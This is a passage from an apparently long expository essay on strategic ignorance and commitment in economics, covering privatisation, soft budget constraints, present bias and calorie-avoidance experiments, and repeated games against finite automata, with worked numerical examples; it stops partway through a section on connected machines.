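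Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, begins with a puzzle about state ownership. A government could run a firm exactly as a private owner would and step in only when it could improve on the owner's decision, so state ownership should never be worse than private ownership. The puzzle goes back at least to the 1930s debate on market socialism, and Schmidt credits the economist Oliver Williamson with stating it most clearly. Schmidt answers that a government able to step in will do so at the wrong times, and that it cannot write a contract covering every future situation to stop itself.

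In his model, the government first decides whether to sell a firm to its manager. The manager then decides how much effort to put into cutting costs, and the owner learns whether the costs are low or high. Finally, the government offers to pay for a certain amount of output.

Suppose, as an invented example, that y units of a service are worth 12y − y²/2 to the public, and that each unit costs either 2 or 4 to produce. If the unit cost is 2, the best output is 10, with a net benefit of 50. If it is 4, the best output is 8, with a net benefit of 32. The chance of the low cost is 20 per cent, or 50 per cent if the manager makes an effort that costs him 3.

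If the government keeps the firm, it sees the cost, covers it and orders the best output. The manager earns a fixed wage, so he makes no effort. The average net benefit is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 32 = 35.6.

If the government sells the firm, it can no longer see the cost. A low-cost owner could claim that his costs were high, collect 4 per unit and keep 2 of that as profit. To get him to admit to low costs and produce 10 units, the government has to leave him as much profit as he would make by lying. Lying would earn him 16 if the government bought 8 units from an owner who reported high costs, so it buys only 6, which reduces the profit from lying to 12.

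Effort makes the manager, as owner, 30 percentage points more likely to earn this 12. That is worth 3.6 to him, more than the 3 that effort costs him, so he makes the effort. The net benefit is 30 at high cost, and the average after subtracting his cost of effort is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 − 3 = 37. The government receives all of this because, when it sells him the firm, it can charge him his expected profit minus his cost of effort.

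The sale therefore gains the government 1.4, but the public gets 6 units instead of 8 when costs are high. If effort did little to reduce costs, selling would only reduce output. In Schmidt's general model, too, the owner works harder than a state employee but less hard than would be ideal. Schmidt's *The costs and benefits of privatization* (1996) describes the sale as a way to make the threat of cutting subsidies credible. A lender has a similar problem making its threats credible when a failed project needs more money. In a version of the model with an employed manager who likes running a large firm, the manager works to keep costs down because he knows that high costs will shrink the firm.

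Schmidt reports that privatised firms are more efficient in many industries, though not all. This fits his model, but it would also fit a theory in which private owners care more about profit, so it is weak evidence that the government's ignorance explains the efficiency. He concedes that the model's main drawback is its assumption that the government knows less about a firm when it is private. His example is British Telecom, whose private owners can choose how to present depreciation and internal prices. Riordan likewise calls it an open question why ownership changes what people know.

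In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has given up the right to overrule a decision gains less from investigating it, so she learns less. This helps explain why a company knows little about its outside suppliers. The explanation works less well for a government that still subsidizes a firm, because the government has good reason to find out the firm's costs and may be able to demand its accounts before paying.

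### A boss who knows too little to overrule

Aghion and Tirole were mainly interested in initiative. In their model, a subordinate looks for a project to propose, and his boss may also study the options. If she learns enough, she chooses the project she likes best. If she learns nothing, she approves his proposal, because some of the alternatives would be disastrous and she cannot tell which. She has formal authority in both cases, but in the second the subordinate makes the real decision. The more often she is informed, the less likely his work is to affect the outcome, so he does less of it.

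Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the employer's favourite project is worth 10 to her and the employee's is worth 8 to her on average. The probability that he finds his project is 0.8 times the probability that she is uninformed.

| Chance that the boss is informed | Chance that the subordinate finds a project | Boss's average payoff, before the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
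| 0.2 | 0.64 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

A boss who is informed a fifth of the time does slightly worse than one who is never informed. Her occasional interference reduces the subordinate's initiative, and she loses more from that than she gains from better choices. A boss who always knows the best project does better than either, because she doesn't need the subordinate's ideas. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that bosses will keep control of matters they already know well.

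This boss benefits from ignorance because it makes her promise to let good proposals through credible, whereas ignorance helps Crémer's employer make a threat credible. Hiding what she knows about the options would therefore not help her if she still used that knowledge to overrule people. She can also make the promise credible by giving the subordinate an irrevocable right to decide, or by supervising so many people that she has little time for each. Aghion and Tirole also suggest requiring several superiors to agree before anyone intervenes, or making a project expensive to reverse once it has begun, so that she steps in only when the stakes are high. A boss who deals with the same people repeatedly can build a reputation for leaving small matters alone.

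Subordinates may help keep an employer uninformed. If their aims differ enough from hers, they hold back what they know, because telling her would make it easier for her to overrule them. By contrast, the able worker in Crémer's setting has an incentive to tell his employer what he knows after a failure, which makes it harder for her to stay uninformed.

A strong threat of dismissal can discourage initiative. In *Constraining to Motivate*, a delegate can put effort into finding out whether a moderate or a more extreme policy is right. If he worries about keeping his post, he may choose the moderate policy without investigating, because it makes him look safe. For some levels of required effort, he would have investigated and acted on the answer if his post were secure. An employer who stays ignorant to make dismissal more frightening may therefore get more effort on tasks with clear results,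 but less investigation from people whose job is to find out what should be done.

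## How can a lender make its refusal to pay again believable?

A bank whose borrower has failed to finish a project on time is in much the same position as Crémer's employer after a bad result. It may have threatened to stop paying, but the first loan is already spent, and a second might recover part of it. Borrowers who foresee this have little reason to fear failure. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this problem in 1979 and named it the soft budget constraint, which a firm has if it expects someone to refinance it even after it fails. Kornai argued that state firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses.

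Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, found that a refusal to pay again is more believable when the lender has run out of money and would have to turn to another lender that knows less about the project. They wanted an explanation that would hold even if every lender cared only about profit, rather than one that relied on politics, such as governments' dislike of unemployment.

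### Why a large bank pays again

In their model, good projects take one period to complete and poor ones take two. Each needs one unit of capital per period and earns nothing until it is complete. Entrepreneurs have no capital. They know how good their projects are, but a bank finds out only after lending the first unit. The bank can claim all the money a project visibly earns. The entrepreneur gets private benefits, such as perks, reputation or whatever she can quietly divert.

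The bank can also monitor a poor project, which here means supervising it to make success more likely. Crémer's employer, by contrast, monitors to learn how able a worker is. In an invented example, monitoring at level a costs the bank 2a², and the poor project then returns 3 with probability a and nothing otherwise. A bank that will keep the whole return maximizes 3a − 2a², so it chooses a = 0.75. The expected return is 2.25, which leaves 1.125 after the cost of monitoring. A good project returns 1.5 and needs no monitoring.

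| | Bank | Entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Poor project, stopped after one period | −1 | −0.2 |
| Poor project, refinanced by a large bank | −0.875 | 0.5 |

Once the bank has lent one unit to a poor project, a second unit costs it 1 and brings in 1.125. It therefore pays again and loses 0.875 overall instead of 1. The entrepreneur applied because she expected this. If 70 per cent of entrepreneurs have good projects, the bank earns an average of about 0.09 per applicant. It would earn 0.35 per entrepreneur if those with poor projects did not apply.

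A clause that forbids refinancing would not help, because both sides would want to renegotiate it. A threat of jail would not help either if the project can't be finished without the entrepreneur. The bank might do better by offering a little over 0.5 to anyone who returns the first loan unused. Entrepreneurs with poor projects would accept and those with good ones would refuse, so the bank would lose less than 0.875. Dewatripont and Maskin answer that this offer would also attract people with hopeless projects, whom the bank would normally have caught before they spent anything.

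### Why small banks refuse

Suppose the same capital is divided between two banks with one unit each. The first bank lends its unit, discovers that the project is poor and has nothing left to lend. The second unit has to come from the second bank, which cannot see how closely the first has been monitoring. The second bank will lend only if it expects to get back 1 on average, so if it expects monitoring at level a, it demands a repayment of 1/a out of the 3 that a success would bring.

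This demand weakens the first bank's incentive to monitor, because the bank bears the whole cost of monitoring but keeps only part of the return. The second bank can foresee this and will ask for a larger share.

| Monitoring the second bank expects | What it demands from a success | What the first bank would keep | Monitoring the first bank would then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
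| 0.42 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | nothing | 0 |

The first bank would always monitor less than the second bank expects, so the two cannot agree on a deal and the project stops after one period. An entrepreneur with a poor project would then end up with −0.2, which is worse than having no project, so she doesn't apply and the banks finance only good projects. The threat of stopping the project would not deter her if she gained from even one period of funding.

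In the general model, the two systems choose different projects when one more unit of capital put into a poor project returns more than 1 after monitoring costs under the large bank, but less than 1 under small ones. If it returns less than 1 even under the large bank, no bank refinances poor projects. If it returns more than 1 under both systems, all banks do, and dividing the capital only makes monitoring worse. In the example, the systems differ when a success returns between about 2.83 and 4. At 4, a poor project would cover its full cost from the start.

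The refusal is believable only if the first bank has no more money to lend and the second bank can't see how much it monitors. If the first bank had a second unit of its own, it would lend it without needing the second bank's help, so what the second bank could see wouldn't matter. If the first bank had no money but the second bank could see its monitoring, it would monitor at 0.75, give the second bank 1.33 if the project succeeded, and still be 0.125 better off than if it abandoned the project.

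Other economists have reached similar results in models without hidden monitoring. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) surveys models in which having many creditors makes renegotiation slow or costly. In one, by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu, two investors each hold private information about how best to rescue a project. Each has a reason to misreport it, so they may prefer to close the project rather than risk choosing a bad plan. Investors who want to commit to refusing a rescue can therefore arrange in advance to hold different information.

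Dewatripont and Maskin also let investors choose the size of their banks. With the numbers above, a large bank must keep about 0.38 of the profit from each good project to cover its losses on poor ones. A small bank has no such losses and can offer better terms, so it wins the good entrepreneurs and drives the large bank out. "Small" means illiquid, so an enormous bank with all its money tied up counts as small, and a state that can print money counts as the largest possible lender.

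### Good projects that take time

A lender that never pays again will also stop projects that deserve more time. Suppose good entrepreneurs can choose a third kind of project, which takes two periods and returns 3.5. After the first period, it looks just like a poor project.

If small banks assume that any unfinished project is poor, they won't refinance it. Good entrepreneurs then choose the quick project that returns 1.5, so the banks never see an unfinished project that would prove them wrong. A large bank that entered this market would attract every entrepreneur with a poor project but only its share of good entrepreneurs, who would still bring it quick projects, so it would lose money. This equilibrium exists even if nearly all entrepreneurs are good.

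The same economy can have another equilibrium, with large banks and long projects. The banks cannot tell excellent projects from poor ones while the projects are under way, so they monitor all of them, but only at 0.225. With 70 per cent good entrepreneurs, the average profit is about 0.55 per entrepreneur, compared with 0.35 when small banks finance only quick projects. Competition passes this profit to the good entrepreneurs, who get 0.79 each on top of their private benefits, instead of 0.5. The poor ones get 0.5 instead of nothing, and banks break even in both equilibria. Nobody is worse off with large banks, but a single bank can move the economy from one equilibrium to the other only if it is big enough to serve much of the market.

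Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could explain why German and Japanese firms, with their close ties to banks, seemed less focused on short-term profit than American and British ones. They call the model highly stylized and note that German firms relied less on outside finance than commonly supposed. The comparison also made Japan look better than it should have. By 2001, Maskin and Xu were citing an estimate that rescuing Japan's banks had cost 30 per cent of its national income.

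### Evidence on soft budgets

The best direct test comes from Sweden, where the central government gave local governments 1,408 discretionary grants between 1979 and 1992. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, used these grants to study how the prospect of a rescue affects borrowing, and estimated that a local government raises its debt by more than 20 per cent on average when its budget constraint goes from hard to soft. This supports the first half of the theory, that borrowers behave differently when they expect help. It doesn't test whether a poorer or less informed lender would have made them more careful.

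The evidence on that second half is suggestive but not conclusive. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued that a central planner who cannot stop bad projects later has to screen them at the start, which works only when experts already understand the technology. Maskin and Xu point out that the Soviet Union did well in aerospace, where the physics was familiar, and badly in computing, where the science was new. They also describe work on China, which gave local governments control of much public money before the reforms of the late 1970s, but not enough for them to keep rescuing loss-making firms. Both cases fit the theory, but the economies differed in many other ways, and the Chinese lenders were short of money, with no sign that ignorance mattered.

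Having many commercial banks doesn't remove the problem either, because a central bank still backs them. Maskin and Xu cite a sample of 104 failing banks, of which 73 were rescued and 31 were liquidated.

A fully informed lender can also believably refuse to pay again if it has a better use for its money. In the example, a second unit brings in 1.125. A large, fully informed bank with little money to spare would refuse to pay again if it expected more than that from a new project. Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland used this idea to explain why soft budgets were more common in the former socialist economies, where promising new projects were scarce.

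Reputation is a harder problem for the theory, because a large bank known for toughness might keep poor projects away. Maskin (1996) concedes this in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, and also that the models simply assume the bank cannot acquire such a reputation. In the example, abandoning a poor project costs the large bank only 0.125. If giving in once would bring back all the poor projects, the bank would lose about 0.26 on each later applicant. It therefore does better to refuse if, after each applicant, there is at least a one-in-three chance that another will come, as there would be for almost any bank.

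A government that also cares about entrepreneurs finds it harder to refuse them more money. If it gives their private benefits the same weight as money, it loses 0.825 by abandoning a poor project and gains only about 0.11 per applicant by preventing later ones. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of another applicant is at least 88 per cent. A state that lends for decades should meet even this condition, unless its officials look no further than the next election or outsiders cannot tell a rescue from an ordinary loan. Centralised lending alone therefore does not seem to fully explain soft budgets, and politics probably matters more than it does in the basic model.

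Firms can exploit such a government by staying weak on purpose. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist could cut its costs with a free investment. Suppose the firm would make a profit of 2 if it invested and lose 1 by operating if it didn't. If its output is worth 10 to the public and it can bargain for half of that as a subsidy, not investing leaves it with 4, the subsidy of 5 minus the loss of 1. Here Schelling's principle that weakness can be strength favors the borrower. This strategy fails when the industry has many firms, because the government needs to keep only a few of them going and no firm can be sure of being chosen.

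### Rescuers who learn too late

Better information can soften a budget constraint even when there is only one possible rescuer. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Antoine Faure-Grimaud in which a regulator can divert money to a firm to save a project. Because this is expensive, a regulator that can't tell whether the project will fail leaves the firm alone, and the manager works hard. Once the firm's shares trade on a stock market, the regulator can detect trouble from a falling price and rescue exactly the projects that need it, so the manager stops working hard.

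They draw similar conclusions from two other models. In one, a government in a transition economy may do better to put outsiders in charge of its banks, because the existing managers know the borrowers well enough to profit from refinancing them. In the other, by Janet Mitchell, troubled banks keep rolling over bad loans because they expect the government to save them all if enough fail together. A government that checks banks less closely will classify fewer of them as insolvent, which makes a general rescue less likely. This advice looks risky because some of the banks that escape notice will be insolvent, and their losses may grow.

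In *Uncertainty as commitment*, Nosal and Ordonez (2016) study a government that cannot credibly promise not to rescue banks. At the start of a crisis, the government usually doesn't know whether the whole financial system is in danger, so it may wait to see what happens in the markets. The delay hurts the banks that perform worst. Each bank therefore tries to take less risk than its rivals, and this restraint can make crises milder.

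The government's ignorance in this model has a similar effect to strategic ignorance, but the government didn't choose it and would presumably prefer to know at once how serious the crisis is. The argument implies that faster and better data on banks could make them less careful, but it depends on the banks expecting the delay to hurt. If the government were likely to rescue everyone at the first sign of trouble, whether or not it understood the crisis, its uncertainty would not make anyone careful.

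### Contracts that leave something unobserved

In all these cases, ignorance helps one side stick to a threat. It can also help two parties keep an agreement they both want. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, show this for a manager who wants insurance from the owner of a firm. Letting the owner observe more sometimes hurts when the two can renegotiate, but it could never hurt if they could rule out renegotiation, because the contract could then ignore the extra information.

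Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager signs a contract to do a task that is equally likely to be easy or hard to share with an assistant. He learns which only after signing. After wages, an assistant is worth 8 to him in the easy case and 2 in the hard case. Buying equipment before hiring raises the assistant's value to 9 in the easy case but is useless in the hard case. The manager dislikes risk and would like the owner to pay him more in the hard case, but the owner can't see which case it is, and the manager could lie.

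If the owner sees only whether he hires an assistant, the contract can pay him 4.5 when he hires nobody and charge him 4.5 when he hires someone. In the hard case he hires nobody and gets 4.5. In the easy case he buys the equipment, hires an assistant and gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. He gains nothing by pretending the task is hard, because he would have to do without an assistant. On average the owner pays nothing.

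If the owner can also see the equipment, a manager who buys none appears to have learned that the task is hard. Both sides would then gain if the owner let him hire an assistant after all, since that creates 2 of extra value to share. But in the easy case he could also skip the equipment, claim that the task was hard, and get both the insurance payment and an assistant worth 8 to him. To remove this temptation, the contract must keep the two payments close together, which leaves him with 8.5 in the easy case and 2.5 in the hard one. The contract could instead ban equipment, so that buying none would reveal nothing, but he would then end up with 4 in each case. If he dislikes risk enough, he prefers the contract under which the owner never sees the equipment.

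This result depends on what the owner chooses not to observe. Dewatripont and Maskin prove it for cases where equipment is expensive, labour is cheap and the manager's circumstances vary widely. The manager then buys little equipment when the task is hard, whether or not the owner observes it, so observing equipment adds little. If equipment is cheaper than labour, the owner should observe both.

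The owner must also be unable to inspect the investment later. She can sometimes ensure this by not sending anyone to check at the outset, for instance when the investment is intangible and leaves little to inspect afterwards. Even if she can't see how much the manager invested, she may still be able to propose new terms that suit them both once she knows he has finished investing. The contract is therefore safest if she also doesn't know when he invests.

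## Can people restrain themselves by not finding out?

A woman who decides on Monday not to smoke at Friday's party has to rely on her Friday self. Monday's self is the principal and Friday's self is her delegate. They share a body and a memory, but Friday's self will care more about the pleasure of smoking because it will be immediate. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) showed in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* that such a person may do better if she never fully learns how harmful her habit would be, even when the information is free.

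### Present bias

Economists call this extra weight on the immediate moment present bias. A present-biased person counts today's payoff in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β, which is less than 1. If u0 is her payoff today and u1, u2 and so on are her later payoffs, she judges her options today by

u0 + β × (δ × u1 + δ² × u2 + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, which shrinks a payoff a little more for each period of delay. In the examples below, δ is 1 and β is 0.5, so she gives every later payoff half the weight of an immediate one.

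Suppose smoking on Friday would give someone a pleasure of 1 and do her some harm years later. On Friday, she weighs the full pleasure against half the harm, so she smokes if the harm is less than 2. On the Monday before, both are still in the future, so she halves both and wants to smoke on Friday only if the harm is less than 1.

| Harm | What Monday's self wants | What Friday's self does |
|---|---|---|
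| Below 1 | Smoke | Smoke |
| Between 1 and 2 | Abstain | Smoke |
| Above 2 | Abstain | Abstain |

Now suppose she knows only that the harm is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.3. The average is 2.4, so an uninformed Friday's self values smoking at 1 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.2 and abstains, as Monday's self wants. If she learns that the harm is 3.3, she still abstains. If she learns that it is 1.5, smoking is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to her and she gives in. Monday's self counts that as a loss of 0.5, and it happens half the time, so learning the truth costs her 0.25 on average. (She halves all of these amounts on Monday, which doesn't change the comparison.)

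If the harm is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 4.3, the average is still 2.4 and she still abstains when uninformed. But if she learns that the harm is 0.5, she smokes and Monday's self approves. Learning is then worth 0.25.

Mildly reassuring news is therefore dangerous, because it tempts the later self to indulge when indulging is not sensible. This happens when the harm is between 1 and 1/β. For a person with a β of 0.8, the range ends at 1.25, so learning that the harm was 1.5 would be safe.

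Ignorance also helps only if uncertainty is already keeping her from smoking. If the harm is either 1.5 or 2.3, she smokes when uninformed, so learning the harm can only help her, by keeping her from smoking if it is 2.3. Golman and colleagues give Carrillo and Mariotti's example of nonsmokers who overestimate the health risks and avoid more accurate figures because they fear they would start smoking.

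### Why the later self might not look

A person who decides on Monday not to read about smoking achieves little if her Friday self can look up the answer at the party. Her Friday self would want to, because she has an even chance of learning something that lets her smoke and gain 0.25.

In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a person faces a temptation repeatedly, can gather free evidence each time, and cannot bind herself either to abstain or to stop gathering evidence. They show that there can be equilibria in which she stops before she knows the whole truth. Every such equilibrium is better for all her successive selves than the one in which she learns everything.

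Suppose that after each party there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so she can expect three more on average. If she looks tonight and the harm is 1.5, she gains 0.25 by smoking. But her later selves will also know the harm and will smoke at every party. Tonight's self counts each later party as a loss of 0.25, or 0.75 in all on average, so she prefers not to look. She has the same preference whenever another party is more likely than not.

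This restraint also depends on her trusting her later selves. If she expects to look next time anyway, she might as well look now, so full learning is an equilibrium too. She would also look at a party she knew was the last, because she would have nothing left to protect. She would then have no reason to hold back at the party before it, and so on back to the first. This kind of restraint therefore suits habits with no obvious end better than a temptation she will face a few times.

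People who restrain themselves this way should hold on to exaggerated fears longer than exaggerated hopes, because they stop learning when early evidence is frightening and keep learning when it is reassuring. Brocas and Carrillo (2000) likewise conclude that strategic ignorance should systematically bias what people think they stand to gain.

### Learning only part of the truth

Partial information can also help people restrain themselves. In *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) study warnings designed for present-biased consumers and find that it works best to warn everyone whose risk is above a certain level, without giving further detail.

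Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5 or 3.3. With no information she smokes, because the average is below 2, and her earlier self expects to lose 0.77. With full information she smokes at 0.5 and 1.5, and her earlier self's gain and loss cancel out. If a doctor tells her only whether the harm is above 1, she smokes at 0.5 and abstains otherwise, because the average of 1.5 and 3.3 is 2.4, which is above 2. Her earlier self then expects to gain 0.17.

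The warning fails if it covers too many mild cases. If the three levels were 1.2, 1.5 and 2.6, a warning to everybody would imply an average harm below 2, and nobody would heed it. A warning for the two higher levels would work, but people at 1.2 would keep smoking against the wishes of their earlier selves. Mariotti and colleagues suggest that this may be why warnings about alcohol work best when they address a small high-risk group, such as pregnant women. The doctor must also refuse to tell patients who get the warning which level they are at.

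### Confidence and effort

Present bias makes people give up too easily as well as indulge too much, because they must make the effort now and get the benefits later. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) applies Carrillo and Mariotti's idea to people who are unsure of their own ability.

Suppose a student loses 1 unit of well-being by studying and gains 4 later if he passes an exam. His earlier self wants him to study if that would give him more than a 25 per cent chance of passing. When the time comes, he gives the later gain only half its value, so he studies only if the chance is above 50 per cent. If his chance is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent, he expects 60 per cent and studies, which is worth 1.4 to his earlier self. If he first takes a practice test that reveals which chance he has, he gives up at 40 per cent, even though his earlier self would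 still want him to study, and the average value falls to 1.1.

But skipping the practice test to stay confident can leave the student worse off. If the two possible chances were 10 and 95 per cent, he would still study when uninformed, but at 10 per cent he would be wasting his time, and taking the test would leave him 0.3 better off on average. A student with too little confidence to study without feedback can only gain from it.

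Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person prefers not to know his ability, anyone more confident facing the same task will also prefer not to know. But more confident people won't necessarily try harder to avoid finding out. If the first student were 90 per cent sure of having the higher chance, ignorance would prevent an expected later loss of only 0.06 instead of 0.3, because he would be unlikely to get bad news. Since he gives later losses half weight, he would accept a loss today of only up to 0.03 to stay ignorant, compared with 0.15 at his original confidence. This matters for what psychologists call self-handicapping, such as drinking before a test so that a failure reveals little about one's ability.

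People can also forget bad news after receiving it, but they may know that they do this. Suppose a student's chance of success is equally likely to be 30 or 65 per cent, and he knows that he always forgets discouraging results. Remembering no failures then doesn't reassure him, so he puts his chance at 47.5 per cent and doesn't study. If his chance is really 65 per cent, he would have studied if he remembered results accurately. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who noted down unwelcome facts at once because he had found that he forgot them more easily than favourable ones.

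There is some evidence that discouraging news makes people perform worse. A review by Golman and colleagues describes a study by Goulas and Megalokonomou of Greek students who took a national exam twice. Low achievers who saw how they compared with their classmates did 0.3 standard deviations worse the second time than similar students who didn't, while high achievers did 0.2 better. The review also describes an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner, who paid people either €1 or €0.10 for each tedious task. Given the choice, 31.6 per cent declined to learn their rate before starting. They did as much work as people who knew they had the high rate and more than people who knew they had the low one. Golman and colleagues call avoiding the information an effective strategy, which is true if the aim was to keep working. But someone earning €0.10 a task may have been right to slow down, so the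 result doesn't show that ignorance left these people better off.

### Ignorance as an excuse

People also avoid information so that they can indulge more comfortably. Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, invited 148 people in Stockholm to lunch and offered them chicken with bulgur or roast beef with noodles. The diners knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. After choosing, 93 of them could take either a sheet identifying the high-calorie meal or a blank one. The other 55 received the information automatically. Everyone could then switch meals.

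Fifty-four of the 93 (58 per cent) took the blank sheet. Among people who had first picked the chicken, the 900-calorie meal, those with a choice of sheets ate 676 calories on average, compared with 558 for those who received the information automatically. The whole difference came from people who took the blank sheet. They averaged 798 calories, while those who chose to look averaged 546.

These diners ate more after avoiding information, unlike Carrillo and Mariotti's nonsmoker, who avoids it and indulges less. In the smoking example, if someone would indulge while uninformed, then from her earlier self's point of view, more information can only help. The diners' earlier selves would presumably have wanted them to read the sheet. Thunström and colleagues explain the refusal by guilt, which a diner feels less if she isn't sure she is overeating.

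Giving the information to people who would rather not have it can help tell the two motives apart. Some will indulge more if ignorance was restraining them, but they will indulge less if it was an excuse. Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, ran something close to this test with 201 people in Copenhagen. The 44 who declined calorie information ate an average of 501 calories, compared with 301 for ten people who received it automatically but said afterwards that they would have declined it. This suggests that ignorance was an excuse, although the second group was very small and its answers were hypothetical.

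Timing also helps distinguish restraint from excuse-making. A person seeking restraint has reason to avoid information well before the temptation arrives, while a person seeking an excuse needs to avoid it only when she is about to give in. Both lunch experiments offered the choice with the food in view, so they were more likely to detect excuse-making than restraint.

Woolley and Risen found signs of both motives, according to Golman and colleagues. Of people considering a hypothetical slice of cake, 62.7 per cent didn't want to know its calories, and they were more likely to order it. In another study, museum visitors could take a free bet on a student's grade. When they would win if the student did badly, 57.8 per cent declined to learn the size of the prize, compared with 42.9 per cent when they would win if the student did well. Some visitors were apparently trying to avoid being tempted,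 though the temptation was to make an unkind bet rather than to do something that would harm them later.

The link between excuses and present bias is weaker than the theory suggests. The Stockholm researchers measured present bias with hypothetical questions about money, and the average participant showed none. More biased people were more likely to ignore the calories, but this pattern appeared only after the researchers dropped five extreme answers. In Copenhagen, neither present bias nor a questionnaire on self-control reliably predicted who would decline.

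Nordström and colleagues favour wishful thinking as the explanation instead. People who declined the information guessed on average that their meal had 550 calories, while people who were never offered it guessed 650. But those who already believed they had the light meal would also have seen less point in checking, so self-deception may not explain the whole gap. People's motive for avoiding information affects whether pressing it on them helps. Someone who overeats through weak self-control may be grateful later, but someone who has accepted slightly worse health for peace of mind may not be.

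### Deposits, deadlines and personal rules

Ignorance is a crude way to commit. Mariotti and colleagues note that a person who could bind herself would do best with full information. In the first smoking example, Friday's self gains 0.25 from smoking when the harm is 1.5. If she has given a friend a deposit worth 0.3 to her, which he keeps if she smokes, she can learn exactly how harmful smoking is and still abstain.

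The student could use a deadline with an immediate penalty of 0.3 for missing it. If his chance of passing is 40 per cent, the effort of studying seems to outweigh the benefit by 0.2, so the penalty is enough to make him study. If his chance is 10 per cent, the gap is 0.8, so he accepts the penalty and gives up, as he should. If he didn't know his chance of passing, he would study in both cases.

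When a smoker stakes money on quitting, somebody has to notice a lapse and keep the money. A sympathetic friend may hand it back, much as a large bank lends again to a borrower it meant to punish. Avoiding information requires no enforcer, so it is most useful for private habits that nobody else can check.

A personal rule needs no enforcer either. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and personal rules*, argue that people treat a lapse as evidence of weak willpower, which makes further lapses more likely. Suppose the woman who expects three more parties knows that the harm is 1.5, but believes that if she smokes tonight she will smoke at all of them. She would gain 0.25 now and lose 0.75 later, the same as if she had given up her ignorance, so she abstains even though she knows the harm. Carrillo and Mariotti's result does not cover such rules, because in the equilibria they study her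 behaviour depends on her beliefs about the harm and not on whether she has lapsed before. Bénabou and Tirole warn that people may make their rules too rigid and become misers or workaholics, or develop anorexia.

To restrain themselves by choosing ignorance, people must also foresee their own weakness. Mariotti and colleagues assume that they do, while Thunström and colleagues assume that they don't. A woman who expects to have the same priorities on Friday sees no danger in reading the research. She reads it on Monday, learns that the harm is 1.5, and resolves not to smoke, but smokes on Friday.

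## Can a less able player or deputy be worth more than an able one?

A lack of ability is harder to remedy than the smoker's lack of information, so it may make a stronger commitment. It can help in two ways. A player who cannot adapt may leave a cleverer rival to do all the adapting, and a deputy with poor judgement may be less likely to betray the person who appointed him.

### The tyranny of the weak

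Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between two players, one who can use any strategy and one who can use only a finite automaton, a very simple kind of machine. The paper's subtitle, *The Tyranny of the Weak*, refers to the power the limited player can sometimes have over the other.

A finite automaton has a limited number of states. Each state fixes the machine's action in the current round, and a rule determines the next state based on what the opponent has just done. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, describes one with two states. It repeats one action as long as the opponent makes a certain reply, and switches permanently to another action if the opponent ever does anything else. Ben-Porath notes that the players themselves may have unlimited abilities and may only be using limited devices, such as computers,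 to carry out their strategies. On that reading, the machine is a delegate, and its owner is a principal who can think hard about which machine to send.

The game of Chicken shows why a very simple machine might be the best choice. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. With invented payoffs, listing the machine's owner first:

| Machine | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
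|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Drives straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the machine has a single state, in which it drives straight. The opponent may try driving straight too, and both then get 0. Once he works out that nothing he does will change the machine's behaviour, he swerves, because swerving gives him 1 and driving straight gives him 0. From then on the machine's owner gets 4 a round and the cleverer opponent gets 1. The early crashes don't matter in the theory, which looks at average payoffs over an endless game.

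The owner can count on this because Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best for him whatever machine he faces. He experiments until he understands the machine and then responds to it as well as he can. His ability to learn makes him predictable, and the weaker player can choose a machine that exploits that predictability. Software that changes a shop's prices only once a week may put faster rivals in a similar position.

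A machine with a few more states can practise something closer to blackmail. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting. But suppose the weaker player sends this machine, which starts in state 1:

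| State | Machine's action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects | 1 | 3 |

If the opponent always defects, the machine stays in state 1 and he gets 1 per round. If he defects only when the machine cooperates, he gets 4 in that round, but then he has to cooperate through two of the machine's defections before it cooperates again, so he averages 1.33. If he always cooperates, he alternates between 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5. He therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the machine defects every other round. The machine's owner then averages 3.5, more than either player would get if both always cooperated.

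### Machines that never forgive

Gilboa and Samet's theorem covers only connected machines, which the opponent can move from any state to any other. The three-state machine is connected, because even after a defection the opponent can return it to state 2 by cooperating. A one-state machine is trivially connected. Ben-Porath's two-state machine is not connected, because the opponent cannot make it go back to its first action.

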